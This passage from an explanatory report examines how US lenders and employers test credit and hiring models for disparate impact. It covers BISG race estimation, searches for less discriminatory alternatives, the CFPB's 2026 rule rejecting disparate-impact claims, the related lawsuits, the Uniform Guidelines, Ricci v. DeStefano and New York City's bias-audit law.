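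Reviewers then check the inputs for protected characteristics and proxies. They ask whether each input has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness and measure how closely it correlates with a protected characteristic. A former regulator described lenders' colour-coded lists, on which red inputs are banned, yellow ones need further analysis and green ones have a clear and defensible link to credit. This check is meant to prevent disparate treatment, but it examines inputs one at a time, and several harmless-looking inputs can together reveal a person's race.

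A lender has to compare racial groups to look for disparate impact, but outside mortgages it seldom knows its applicants' race. According to Black and colleagues, lenders can ask borrowers for this information but generally avoid doing so. One reason may be that the law requires lenders who collect it to test for discrimination.

Instead, lenders estimate race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Census figures give the share of people with a particular surname who belong to each racial group, and the method adjusts those shares for the applicant's neighbourhood. Suppose that 40% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black American is six times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The odds change from 40:60 to 240:60, and the estimated probability that the applicant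 is Black rises from 40% to 80%. When the lender calculates approval rates, it can count this person as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one.

BISG estimates of race are often wrong about individuals. A Black applicant with a common surname who lives in a mostly white suburb will count mainly as white. If such applicants are also richer than average, the measured racial gap in approvals may be too large or too small, even in a big sample. Lenders widely adopted BISG after a CFPB white paper indicated that they could use it. Its acceptance also gave them a reason not to ask borrowers their race. For disability and most other protected characteristics, lenders have no established method. One engineer said that firms tested mainly for race and sex and had little interest in going further, because regulators seemed satisfied.

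The fair-lending team next measures the gaps. It may use the selection-rate ratio, which lenders call the adverse impact ratio, or the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. The team checks whether a gap is statistically significant and whether it is large enough to matter in practice. Regulators have set no threshold, so lenders choose their own.

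One lender instead compared the default rates that a model predicted for Black and white borrowers with those groups' past default rates, and rated the model low-risk if it did not widen the historical gap. The hypothetical lender's two-band model would pass because it correctly predicts that 80% of group A and 60% of group B will repay, even though its selection-rate ratio is only 0.5. No perfectly calibrated model could fail this test. The test applies the testing profession's idea of fairness to a legal question about who gets approved. Accurate prediction may well justify a gap in approvals, but a lender that checks only for accuracy will not detect the gap. A lawyer at another firm said the firm often skipped statistical testing altogether if the inputs were ordinary credit data.

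If the gap is too large, the lender searches for a less discriminatory alternative, which here means another model that performs similarly with a smaller gap. Most interviewees described "drop-one" analysis, in which staff remove one input, retrain the model, note the effect on performance and on the gap, and then repeat with the next input. A model with 50 inputs yields 50 alternatives. This works tolerably for a simple scorecard. In a complex model, removing one input may change little because others often carry the same information. Several engineers considered the method obsolete.

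A few lenders build thousands of candidate models with different inputs and settings. Among the models that perform within 1 or 2% of the best, they pick the one with the smallest gap between demographic groups. There may still be no clear winner, because a model that narrows the gap for one group can widen it for another. One engineer described having to satisfy a "2 by 7 matrix" of demographic groups.

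When a gap remains, staff write a business-justification memo, mainly for regulators. It describes the model and its inputs, reports performance and test results, and explains why the lender adopted or rejected any alternative it found. The effects test allowed gaps that a lender could justify. Some lenders cited the profit they would lose, and others argued that the whole industry used the same inputs. According to one engineer, many institutions mostly wanted a search that would look credible to a regulator, which is much less demanding than trying to find a better model.

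### Keeping race data from model builders

Many lenders infer from the ban on disparate treatment that the people who build a model should not see data on race. They divide the work between a "first line", which builds the model, and a "second line", which tests it for bias and alone has access to demographic data. At several firms, the first line may not even see the test results. One engineer told Black and colleagues that if a model did badly, the builders "would just be told to change the model", without learning what was wrong with it.

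This reading of the ban on disparate treatment makes disparate impact harder to reduce. Suppose most of the gap in the hypothetical lender's approvals comes from one input, such as the length of an applicant's current tenancy, and that this input adds little accuracy. A builder who saw the analysis could remove the input in an afternoon. Behind the firewall, the builder has to guess which input to remove, resubmit the model and wait. A vendor said the arrangement requires two complete modelling teams. One engineer, who wanted colleagues to consider fairness while designing a model, left a company partly because the second line was so reluctant to talk.

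Some lenders have loosened the separation. At a few, the first line finishes building the best-performing model it can and only then tests for disparate impact. Another lender gives its builders an automated tool that estimates bias without showing them anyone's race. It limits how often they can use the tool, because a builder who tried 150 variations could work out which inputs track race. A lawyer there called such repeated testing "a backhanded way of getting to the demographic information".

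Black and colleagues think that lenders overestimate the legal risk of debiasing their models, and that a thorough legal review would clear many of the methods they avoid. The usual argument is that using race to decide about an applicant differs from using group statistics to choose between two models. The chosen model never receives race as an input, and two applicants with the same finances get the same score whatever their race. This argument doesn't cover separate cut-offs for each group, because they use race to decide about applicants. Some debiasing techniques are therefore probably lawful and others clearly are not, so a lender has to examine each one.

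Lawyers at some firms have accepted a version of this argument. One engineer's company used demographic data only to compare models after training them, and its compliance staff approved because this kept race at "arm's length". Another engineer's firm went further and used adversarial networks. In the usual form of that technique, a second network learns to predict each applicant's group from the first network's scores, and the first learns to make that prediction harder. The engineer found this far more effective than drop-one analysis, but it uses race during training, so it is harder to defend as mere comparison.

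Lenders have been cautious partly because regulators had encouraged them to reduce bias but had not fully endorsed the newer methods. Examiners have accepted drop-one analysis for years, and a bank that adopts something better may seem to admit that its earlier work was inadequate. A borrower refused by the new model but acceptable to the old one might also sue, arguing that the bank switched models because of race. These are respectable reasons to keep race out of training, but weaker reasons to hide test results from the people who build the models. When the second line tells the builders in the first line to change a model because of a racial gap, race data has already influenced that decision, and the firewall only means that the builders make the change with less information.

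### How much accuracy to give up

Model-risk staff check that a model is sound enough for the lender to rely on, and they want to lose as little accuracy as possible. Fair-lending staff will usually accept a small loss if it substantially narrows a gap between groups. There is no official figure for how much accuracy to give up. One engineer told Black and colleagues that the two sides have to "hash it out", and a vendor called the question "the source of half of my misery in life".

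Some companies allowed no loss of performance, while those that searched more thoroughly accepted a loss of 1 or 2%. They also measured the loss differently. Some used accuracy, some forecast the money they would lose, and others used statistics such as Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS), which measures how well a score separates people who repay from people who default. KS is the share of repayers above the best cut-off minus the share of defaulters above it. In the two-band model, 1,080 of the 1,400 repayers and 120 of the 600 defaulters are in the upper band, so KS is 0.77 minus 0.20, or 0.57.

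A vendor described modellers whose original model had a KS of 0.5 and who would reject alternatives with a KS of 0.49, 0.48 or 0.4. If 600 applicants would default and the lender still approves the same share of good applicants, the model at 0.49 would approve about six more defaulters than the original, and the model at 0.4 about 60 more. A rule that rejects both models ignores how much the lender would lose by using either.

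Under the old effects test, modellers could point out that an alternative had to meet the business need "as well" as the original, and fair-lending staff could reply that the lender had to show that the alternative could not "reasonably" do so. Several interviewees wanted the CFPB to publish a numerical standard. Others had used the lack of one to try better methods than a regulator would have thought to prescribe.

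Two vendors also complained of a double standard. Lenders tolerate some drift, the loss of accuracy that occurs as borrowers and the economy change, before they retrain a model. One vendor asked why a lender that accepts a 2.5 or 5% fall in performance from drift cannot accept a similar fall to reduce disparate impact.

Losing accuracy to drift is not quite the same as losing it by choosing a fairer model. Retraining takes time and money, so tolerating some drift can be sensible, whereas a lender that chooses the fairer model gives up accuracy it already has, and drift will then reduce that model's performance too. But the vendor's complaint is a good answer to anyone who says that no loss is tolerable. A bank that considers a 2% decline too small to act on can hardly tell an examiner that the same decline makes the alternative unfit for its purpose. The complaint does not establish that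 2% is the right limit, which would depend on the size of the loans and on how much the gap would shrink.

Lenders may now have more room to accept such a loss. Burlingham reports in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that federal banking agencies have revised their guidance on model risk to take a more flexible, principles-based approach. Each lender's management decides whether to use that room to narrow gaps.

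### Executives and the fair-lending team

Executives can overrule model-risk and fair-lending staff even when the two groups agree. An engineer told Black and colleagues that the fair-lending team acts as a legal adviser. Under company policy, an executive can decide that a less discriminatory alternative is not worth the cost and accept the legal risk of launching the original model. A lawyer at another firm doubted that regulators expected lenders to lose money to reduce disparities: "I don't think we have to make unprofitable decisions."

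Executives could weigh the chance of a penalty against the expected profit when the law was uncertain. No interviewee described an executive making this calculation about putting race directly into a credit model, because the prohibition is clear. It was much less certain whether a gap in outcomes between groups was lawful, because that depended on whether the business need was legitimate and whether an alternative would have served it as well. In these cases, the legal norm influenced executives' decisions about as much as the most recent enforcement action did.

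When another lender settled a discrimination case, one fair-lending team would tell colleagues that they now had to raise their own standard. Teams also appealed to conscience. One lawyer would ask colleagues whether they would want their grandmother to know what they were doing. Such appeals sometimes worked, but the team had no authority to insist.

### The bureau's case against disparate-impact claims

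In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The CFPB then reviewed Regulation B in line with the order. In its final rule of April 22, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the bureau concluded that the act does not authorise disparate-impact claims.

The bureau's main argument concerns the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. The bureau found no phrase about consequences in the act. In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which makes it unlawful to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The court gave great weight to that phrase because it describes a consequence rather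 than a motive. The Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports when it wrote the effects test into Regulation B in 1977, but the bureau says such reports cannot make up for language missing from the act.

The bureau also argues that lenders who fear disparate-impact claims have to analyse their results by race and may adjust their policies to even out those results. In the bureau's view, this could in some cases mean treating similar people differently because of race, which the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection forbids. It adds that the threat of liability can discourage new products and may burden developers of AI models that could extend credit to more people.

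The interviews only partly support this worry. Many lenders worked hard to keep race data away from model builders, and some rejected any alternative that was less accurate, so the industry does not seem to be balancing its loans by race. But second-line staff did send models back because of racial gaps, and a few lenders chose between models partly by the size of the gap. The bureau objects to this kind of influence even if no individual's race enters the score.

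### The critics' reply

Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the bureau's proposal opposed it. NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs in one of the lawsuits against the rule, points out that the Supreme Court used the words "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 case that established disparate impact in employment law. Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it amended the lending act in 1976. A Senate report from that year says courts may look at the effects of a creditor's practices as well as the creditor's motives.

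Other critics cite the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans. It has no phrase about consequences either, but the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in 2015. The CFPB replies that the section's exemption for property appraisers would be pointless unless such claims existed, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has nothing comparable. Critics answer that that act requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that a lender can also violate it unintentionally. The bureau takes the provision to cover degrees of intention, including recklessness, which is a possible reading but not the most natural one.

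Court decisions favour the critics, but only weakly. By the bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the act, and two have assumed without deciding that the act allows them. None of the four analysed the act's text closely, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

Critics also argue that claims based on intent cannot replace claims based on results, especially for AI models, because the developers of a model trained on thousands of variables may have had no intent to discriminate. The CFPB answers that policy cannot override the law, and that if the act provides no remedy for unintended harm, Congress chose that outcome. This position is consistent, but it holds only if the bureau has read the act correctly.

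### The lawsuits and the law that remains

On May 27, 2026, the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington to have the rule set aside. Public Citizen's *Groups Sue CFPB to Block Dismantling of Fair and Affordable Credit Protections* identifies two of the plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, as fair-lending compliance firms, which have a commercial interest in the outcome. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on July 21. Both sides are asking for judgment without a trial, and the last brief is due on January 12, 2027. The losing side will probably appeal, and the case may reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority could well agree with the bureau.

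The National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts filed the second lawsuit on October 29. Rouzer explains that they also challenge the new limits on special purpose credit programs and the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit. The old ban had, for example, stopped lenders from avoiding Black neighbourhoods when placing branches or advertising.

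The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits disparate treatment, and lenders must still tell refused applicants why and keep records of applications. A borrower can also bring a disparate-impact claim under the act, although NCLC notes that the court would first have to reject the bureau's interpretation. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute.

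Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation, but the repeal would not change the Supreme Court's interpretation of the act. According to NCLC, the act also covers some loans that look like ordinary consumer credit, such as a loan to repair a house. A personal lender therefore has to know what a loan is for to determine which law applies.

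State law covers much of the rest. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that credit decisions with a disparate impact may be unlawful there. New Jersey adopted a detailed rule in December 2025, which state officials say applies to automated lending decisions. The Mortgage Bankers Association is suing to block the rule, which it describes as stricter than federal law. According to Romero, the association says that a challenger can rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and that the lender must prove no less discriminatory alternative existed. No judge had ruled on the suit when it was reported in September.

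### Company policy without the federal requirement

People who had worked in fair lending expected little from company policy alone. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that the firm would not review its models without the legal risk. A vendor said that nobody did the work out of kindness. Another, who knew the insurance industry, had seen no regular testing for bias there and did not expect any until the law required it. These predictions come from people whose jobs depended on regulation, but they are still the best evidence available because the interviewees had watched executives decide what to pay for.

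The pressure on lenders may also have eased well before July 2026. While the effects test was still in Regulation B, the bureau said in a memo that it would no longer examine lenders for bias on the basis of statistics alone. Since examinations had motivated lenders more than lawsuits had, some may have cut back then.

The CFPB expects lenders to save money on testing models, documenting business needs and evaluating alternatives. It also says that the rule does not require them to change anything, and that they will keep reviewing their policies to find profitable customers. The profit motive gives a lender a reason to look for creditworthy people whom its model overlooks, but no reason to accept even a small loss of profit in exchange for a smaller gap. Under the rule, a lender can therefore continue to reject every alternative that reduces accuracy, while one that tolerates a 1 or 2% loss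 needs a justification other than profit.

Several commenters, including industry groups, asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders could keep using estimates of race to test their own lending. The bureau declined, saying that the subject was too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over other laws. Its new commentary prohibits proxies designed with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected characteristic. A rejected applicant might cite the word "advantaging" against a lender that chose a model because it approved more Black borrowers. The claim would be weak if the model used ordinary financial inputs and predicted repayment about as well as the old one, but no court has settled the point. One lawyer had already told Black and colleagues that testing without a legal mandate can create legal risk, presumably because a lender that finds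 a disparity and does not address it has created evidence against itself.

How much lenders continue testing will depend largely on what they sell and where. A national bank that offers mortgages needs staff, software and estimates of race for the Fair Housing Act anyway, so it can test its personal loans at little extra cost. An anonymous commenter gave the bureau a similar reason why banks' compliance programmes would hardly change. An online company that makes only personal loans, in states that do not recognise disparate impact, has much less reason to continue testing. It faces some risk if the courts reject the rule, since borrowers have five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But that act also protects a lender that relied in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes the regulation down.

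The hypothetical lender's policy on approval rates was always voluntary, so the rule does not end it. The lender's search for less discriminatory alternatives is more vulnerable if the internal record gives "Regulation B" as the only reason for it, because a manager trying to save money could then delete the requirement without appearing to change company policy. To keep the search, the lender would need its own reason for it, such as reaching reliable borrowers whom its earlier models had missed, and a limit on how much accuracy it will give up. It would also have to decide who may override that limit, since executives could overrule the fair-lending team even when examiners visited regularly.

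## Hiring tests in the United States

Disparate impact has a firmer legal basis in hiring than in lending. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 is the main federal law against job discrimination. The Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs*, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, so an agency cannot abolish it by amending a regulation. But the 1991 law also forbids the most direct way of evening out test results between groups, and the psychologists who design hiring tests have their own definition of fairness. A company that sells automated tests has to satisfy all of these rules.

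### What the rules say about equal results

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Guidelines cover anything an employer uses to choose among applicants, which now includes software that ranks CVs or scores video interviews. If the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of "adverse impact", their term for disparate impact.

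The Guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule. Agencies can disregard a ratio below 0.8 if it rests on small numbers. For example, if 4 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women get an interview, the ratio is 0.75, but interviewing one more woman would raise it to 1. Agencies can also act on a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

An employer can keep a test with adverse impact if it validates the test by showing that it is related to the job. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three validation methods in the Guidelines. Criterion-related validation uses data to show that scores predict performance at work. Content validation shows that the test samples the job itself, as a typing test does for a typist. Construct validation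 shows that the test measures a trait, such as patience, that matters for doing the job well.

An applicant who sues under Title VII for disparate impact must show that a particular practice causes it. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less impact that the employer refuses to adopt. Title VII does not require employers to prefer any group to correct an imbalance.

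Since 1991, Title VII has also forbidden employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter test results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to "race-norming", in which state employment offices in the 1980s ranked people who took a federal aptitude test only against others of their own racial group. Two applicants with identical answers could therefore receive different percentiles. The ban is not quite absolute for sex. In 2016 a federal appeals court accepted in principle that the FBI could require 30 push-ups of male trainees and 14 of female trainees, provided the two standards were equally demanding.

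Test designers follow two professional documents. The American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association (APA) and the National Council on Measurement in Education last revised the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* in 2014. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology publishes the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* (2018), which the APA has approved as an authoritative guide to employment testing. Both reject the idea that a fair test must produce equal results for different groups, although the *Standards* treat a gap as a reason to examine the test more closely.

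Psychologists look instead for predictive bias. An analyst fits an equation such as:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

Here "group" is 0 for members of one group and 1 for members of the other. If c and d are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. If d is zero and c is negative, using a single prediction line for everyone would overestimate the performance of the group coded 1. The result depends on how the employer measures performance. If the employer uses supervisors' ratings and those ratings are too low for women, a test that underrates women to the same extent will appear unbiased.

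None of these texts requires equal results, and psychologists see little conflict between their standards and the Guidelines. In testimony published by the EEOC, a SIOP representative said that much of the *Principles* agrees with the Guidelines and also applies to AI-based tests. SIOP's January 2023 position, as summarised on its *Recent Statements* page, is that AI-based tests should meet the same standards as traditional ones.

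### A validated test that fails the four-fifths check

Suppose an insurer wants to hire 400 customer-service staff from 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. An automated test sorts them into three bands. In both groups, 80% of people in the top band would do the job well, compared with 60% in the middle band and 30% in the bottom band, so the test has no predictive bias. The top band contains 250 people from A and 150 from B, the middle band 150 and 200, and the bottom band 100 and 150.

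The insurer hires everyone in the top band. Its selection rates are 50% and 30%, so the ratio is 0.6. A validation study could still justify the test in court, because higher scorers perform better.

The low ratio is nonetheless evidence of a weakness that a study of predictive bias would not detect. Across the three bands, 320 people in A and 285 in B would do the job well. If the insurer could identify them all and hired 400 of them at random, the ratio would be about 0.89. Using the actual test, it rejects 38% of the capable applicants in A and 58% of those in B. Most of the gap in hiring arises because the test leads the insurer to reject capable people in the lower bands, where more of group B's applicants are.

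The insurer could raise the ratio to 0.8 by using a lower cut-off for group B. It would hire 222 people from A's top band, all 150 from B's top band and 28 from B's middle band. The expected number of good employees would fall only from 320 to 314, but 28 people in A would lose jobs to lower-scoring applicants because of their group. The 1991 ban forbids the lower cut-off even if it reduces accuracy only slightly.

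### Lawful repairs and what they cost

The insurer could use wider score bands for everyone. If it merges the top and middle bands and picks 400 of the 750 people in them by lottery, it will hire about 213 from A and 187 from B, for a ratio of 0.88. Only 283 of them will be good employees, a loss more than six times as large as under separate cut-offs. Psychologists usually justify a band by the test's margin of error, because two close scores may not reflect a real difference. That reasoning would not justify this band, since people in the original top band clearly do better than those in the middle one. A narrower band would lose fewer good employees but would also close less of the gap.

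Changing the content of the test may work better. Suppose the insurer asks the same 750 people to handle a simulated customer call. If 68% of capable applicants and 18% of the others pass, regardless of group or earlier score, it would hire 217 people from A and 183 from B, and 360 of these 400 would do the job well. The simulation improves the ratio and the quality of recruits because it provides new information about each person. However, it would cost $75,000 at $100 per applicant, and someone would have to design it and check that it predicts performance.

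| | Hired, A / B | Selection-rate ratio | Good employees out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top band only | 250 / 150 | 0.60 | 320 |
| Separate cut-offs (illegal) | 222 / 178 | 0.80 | 314 |
| Wider band and lottery | 213 / 187 | 0.88 | 283 |
| Wider band and simulated call | 217 / 183 | 0.84 | 360 |

An employer can also reweight the components of an existing test, which is cheaper but often not enough. Suppose two groups differ by 0.8 standard deviations on a reasoning test and by 0.2 on a role-play, and that scores on the two are normally distributed and uncorrelated. If the reasoning test counts for 60% of the total, the groups' total scores differ by 0.78 standard deviations. Cutting its weight to 30% reduces the difference to 0.50. If half of the higher-scoring group passes, the lower-scoring group's pass rate rises from 44% to 62% of the higher-scoring group's, which is still below four-fifths.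 The change will also make the total less accurate if reasoning predicts performance better than the role-play does.

If the test is a trained model, the vendor can retrain it on other data or build several versions and choose among them, much as some lenders search for less discriminatory alternatives. The vendor needs job performance records for this, and employers have those only for people they hired. The legal risk depends on the method. If the vendor uses race during training to narrow the gap between racial groups' scores, a rejected applicant could argue that this alters results "on the basis of race". The vendor would reply that it was designing a test that nobody had yet taken.

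### New Haven's firefighters

The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows why the timing of a repair matters. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to lieutenant and captain in its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed, compared with 6 of 19 Black and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates. The Black pass rate was therefore 0.54 times the white rate, and the Hispanic pass rate 0.34 times. The city promoted from the top of the ranking, and no Black candidate had scored high enough for any post then vacant.

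City officials feared that Black firefighters would sue over the disparate impact, so they discarded the results and promoted nobody. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment and won by five votes to four. The majority held that an employer may take race-based action to avoid disparate-impact liability only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. In addition to the failed four-fifths check, the city would have needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative.

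The city had proposed alternatives in court. One was to change the weight of the written exam from 60% to 30% and that of the oral exam from 40% to 70%, which would have let the city consider three Black candidates for the vacancies. The majority replied that this change could well have broken the 1991 ban, and that adopting score bands after seeing the results, to make minority candidates' scores look higher, would have broken it. But the majority allowed employers to consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity.

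The insurer can therefore adopt the simulated call for its next round of hiring, but it should not rescore the applicants it has already tested. This distinction is harder to apply to a model that the vendor retrains every month, because the vendor uses each month's results to design the next test.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the city had good reason to doubt its exams, since other cities used methods that tested command skills better and had less disparate impact. After the decision, Michael Briscoe, a Black firefighter with the best oral score among the lieutenant candidates, sued over the 60/40 weighting, and in 2011 an appeals court let the case proceed.

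The Office of Legal Counsel argues that New Haven's problem is inherent in disparate-impact law, because nearly every hiring process affects some group more than another. It concludes that even race-neutral measures amount to intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". On that view, the insurer could break the law by introducing the simulated call mainly to raise its ratio. That view is hard to reconcile with what the majority in *Ricci* said about designing tests. Still, a cautious insurer would record that using the call would identify 40 more good employees, which is reason enough to adopt it.

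### Vendors' promises and the supply chain

Most employers buy automated tests, and some vendors promise results that neither the law nor the psychologists' standards require. Pymetrics, which sold tests in the form of computer games, said that its models met the four-fifths ratio. It paid researchers at Northeastern University to check, and in 2021 they reported that the company screened its models against the ratio before release. The researchers did not examine whether the games predicted job performance, which a psychologist would have checked first. Meeting the ratio does not show that a test predicts performance, because a test that picks people at random could also meet it.

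A vendor's promise may not protect the employer even if the vendor keeps it. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research and regulations on AI hiring tools, of which more than 250 are on the market. Different companies may supply the software that reads CVs, the model that ranks them and the platform both run on, while the employer sets the cut-off. CV-reading software that shows no bias on its own may contribute to discrimination when an employer combines it with a particular ranking model.

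Suppose a CV reader passes members of group B at 0.9 times the rate for group A, and a ranking model then passes the remaining members of B at 0.85 times the rate for A. Both vendors can truthfully say their products meet the four-fifths rule. But the selection-rate ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, so the employer fails it.

Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that American employment law assumes an employer who controls hiring from beginning to end. In practice, the employer is legally responsible but often gets only a summary of how the vendor's product works. The vendor understands the product but may not see how it performs on a particular employer's applicants. Sharma and Molamohammadi conclude that even if everyone cooperated, no single company would see enough to audit the whole system.

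That conclusion seems too strong for the basic check. An employer knows who applied and whom it hired, so it can calculate the ratio for the whole process without inspecting any vendor's software. It needs the vendors' help to find which component caused a gap and how to fix it. The employer could demand that help in the contract, although a small firm buying from a large vendor has little leverage.

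### Lawyers and data scientists at a French company

Colleagues in the same company can also disagree about what a hiring model may use. *Ethical Considerations in Algorithm Construction* (Coron and Porcher, 2026) describes a French telecommunications company with about 90,000 employees, called Digix in the paper. In 2016 and 2017, Digix developed one algorithm to suggest training courses to staff and another to screen CVs. The company received more than 100,000 CVs a year for 6,000 to 10,000 advertised jobs. The screening algorithm scored each applicant by comparing the words in their CV with those in the advertisement.

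The data scientists wanted to collect as much data as possible, including gender, so they could detect and correct existing bias. The company's lawyers wanted to justify every variable in advance and to leave gender out, since the law forbids discrimination based on it. Human resources (HR) staff worried about lawsuits and tended to follow the lawyers. The lawyers and HR staff together excluded gender and kept data collection to a minimum.

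The lawyers had good reason to keep gender out of the score. But the data scientists were right that someone needs to know applicants' gender to check the results, because the company could not calculate a selection-rate ratio for women without it. As in American lending, a team could satisfy both concerns by hiding gender from the model and giving it to the testers.

The way Digix judged its screening algorithm made such a check more important. A data scientist compared the algorithm's top 20 CVs for each job with the recruiters' top 20 and reported an 84% match. If the recruiters favoured men, the algorithm could score well by doing the same. A psychologist would have compared the algorithm's scores with how people later performed at work.

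This evidence is detailed but covers only one company, so it does not show how common such disputes are. One of the two researchers managed the project on training courses and collected notes and documents without telling colleagues about the study. They formally interviewed only two people, both data scientists, so the views of lawyers and HR staff come from meetings and internal papers. American teams also start from a different position, because the Uniform Guidelines have long called for employers to keep records of applicants' race and sex.

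### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, made those figures public for some automated tools. An employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates for a job in the city must have an independent auditor examine it every year, and must publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the selection-rate ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, such as Hispanic women. If a tool scores candidates instead of simply passing or rejecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

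Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so the insurer could publish its ratio of 0.6 and continue to use the test. The audit does not cover age or disability, and the auditor need not check whether the test predicts job performance. The Guidelines, from which the law takes its measure, would require this validation if the ratio were low.

The law also leaves employers to decide whether it covers their software. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so a company can conclude that its recruiters make the real decisions and that it needs no audit. Sharma and Molamohammadi add that it is unclear what "the tool" means when several products work together, or whether an updated model needs a new audit. The law places no duties on vendors, who can refuse to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets.

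Researchers who checked 391 employers in 2024 found that only 18, or about 5%, had published audit reports, and called the result "null compliance". The other 373 had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used a covered tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. Nobody outside a company can tell why it published no report, which is a serious flaw in a law meant to inform the public.

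The published audits have problems too. According to Sharma and Molamohammadi, an analysis of 116 of them found missing demographic data, unclear methods and unsuitable measures. Some described the make-up of the candidates who advanced, which is hard to interpret without knowing who applied. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17.

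### The Guidelines in December 2026

The federal agencies that wrote the Guidelines are abandoning them. In its opinion of June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel told the EEOC that the Guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race. It also objected to the burden of validation, counting 34 "essential" documentation items for a criterion-related study, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation. In its view, aptitude tests and similar requirements are presumptively job-related, and an employer only needs to show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose.

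The office also says that an applicant's proposed alternative must match the employer's method in cost as well as effectiveness. If the cost is reasonably debatable, the claim fails. The insurer could then reject the simulated call because of the $75,000, even though the simulation would find better employees and narrow the gap.

This reading makes "business necessity" a much weaker requirement. It also fits poorly with the statute's history. The office supports its point about cost with *Wards Cove*, which the Supreme Court decided on June 5, 1989, but in 1991 Congress directed courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989. The words the office quotes do come from a 1988 opinion, but only four justices joined that part.

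Psychologists want to keep the Guidelines. SIOP's *The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2025) describes them as a research-based framework for hiring on merit. SIOP also warns that without them employers would face more legal challenges and be less sure how to defend themselves. Its members earn money from validation studies, so they have an interest in the outcome. The warning is still persuasive, because Title VII will require proof that a test is job-related even if no agency explains what counts as proof.

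The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal civil service hiring, has removed the Guidelines from its regulations but still requires federal hiring tests to be job-related and professionally developed. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations*, in effect since October 26, repealed rules for federal contractors, including the department's copy of the Guidelines.

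The EEOC's version appears to have remained in effect into December, as the commission does not appear to have published a final rule rescinding it by early that month. The law firm Ogletree Deakins reported in July that the commission planned to issue the rule in November, with effect from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* says that a proposal to rescind the guidelines has gone to the White House for review. The government has also renewed its approval of the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, according to DirectEmployers (2026), an employers' association. That renewal came two weeks after the Justice Department's opinion.

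Federal enforcement against disparate impact had largely stopped before then. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the EEOC had decided to end its disparate impact investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may contain biases. The commission still sues over other kinds of discrimination. Littler (2026), another law firm, counted about 97 EEOC lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year that ended in September, a similar number to the year before.

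Applicants can still sue for disparate impact themselves. The opinion does not have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, although employers will probably repeat its arguments in court. Applicants' larger obstacle is getting evidence, as it is for rejected borrowers, and the EEOC was best placed to gather it.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

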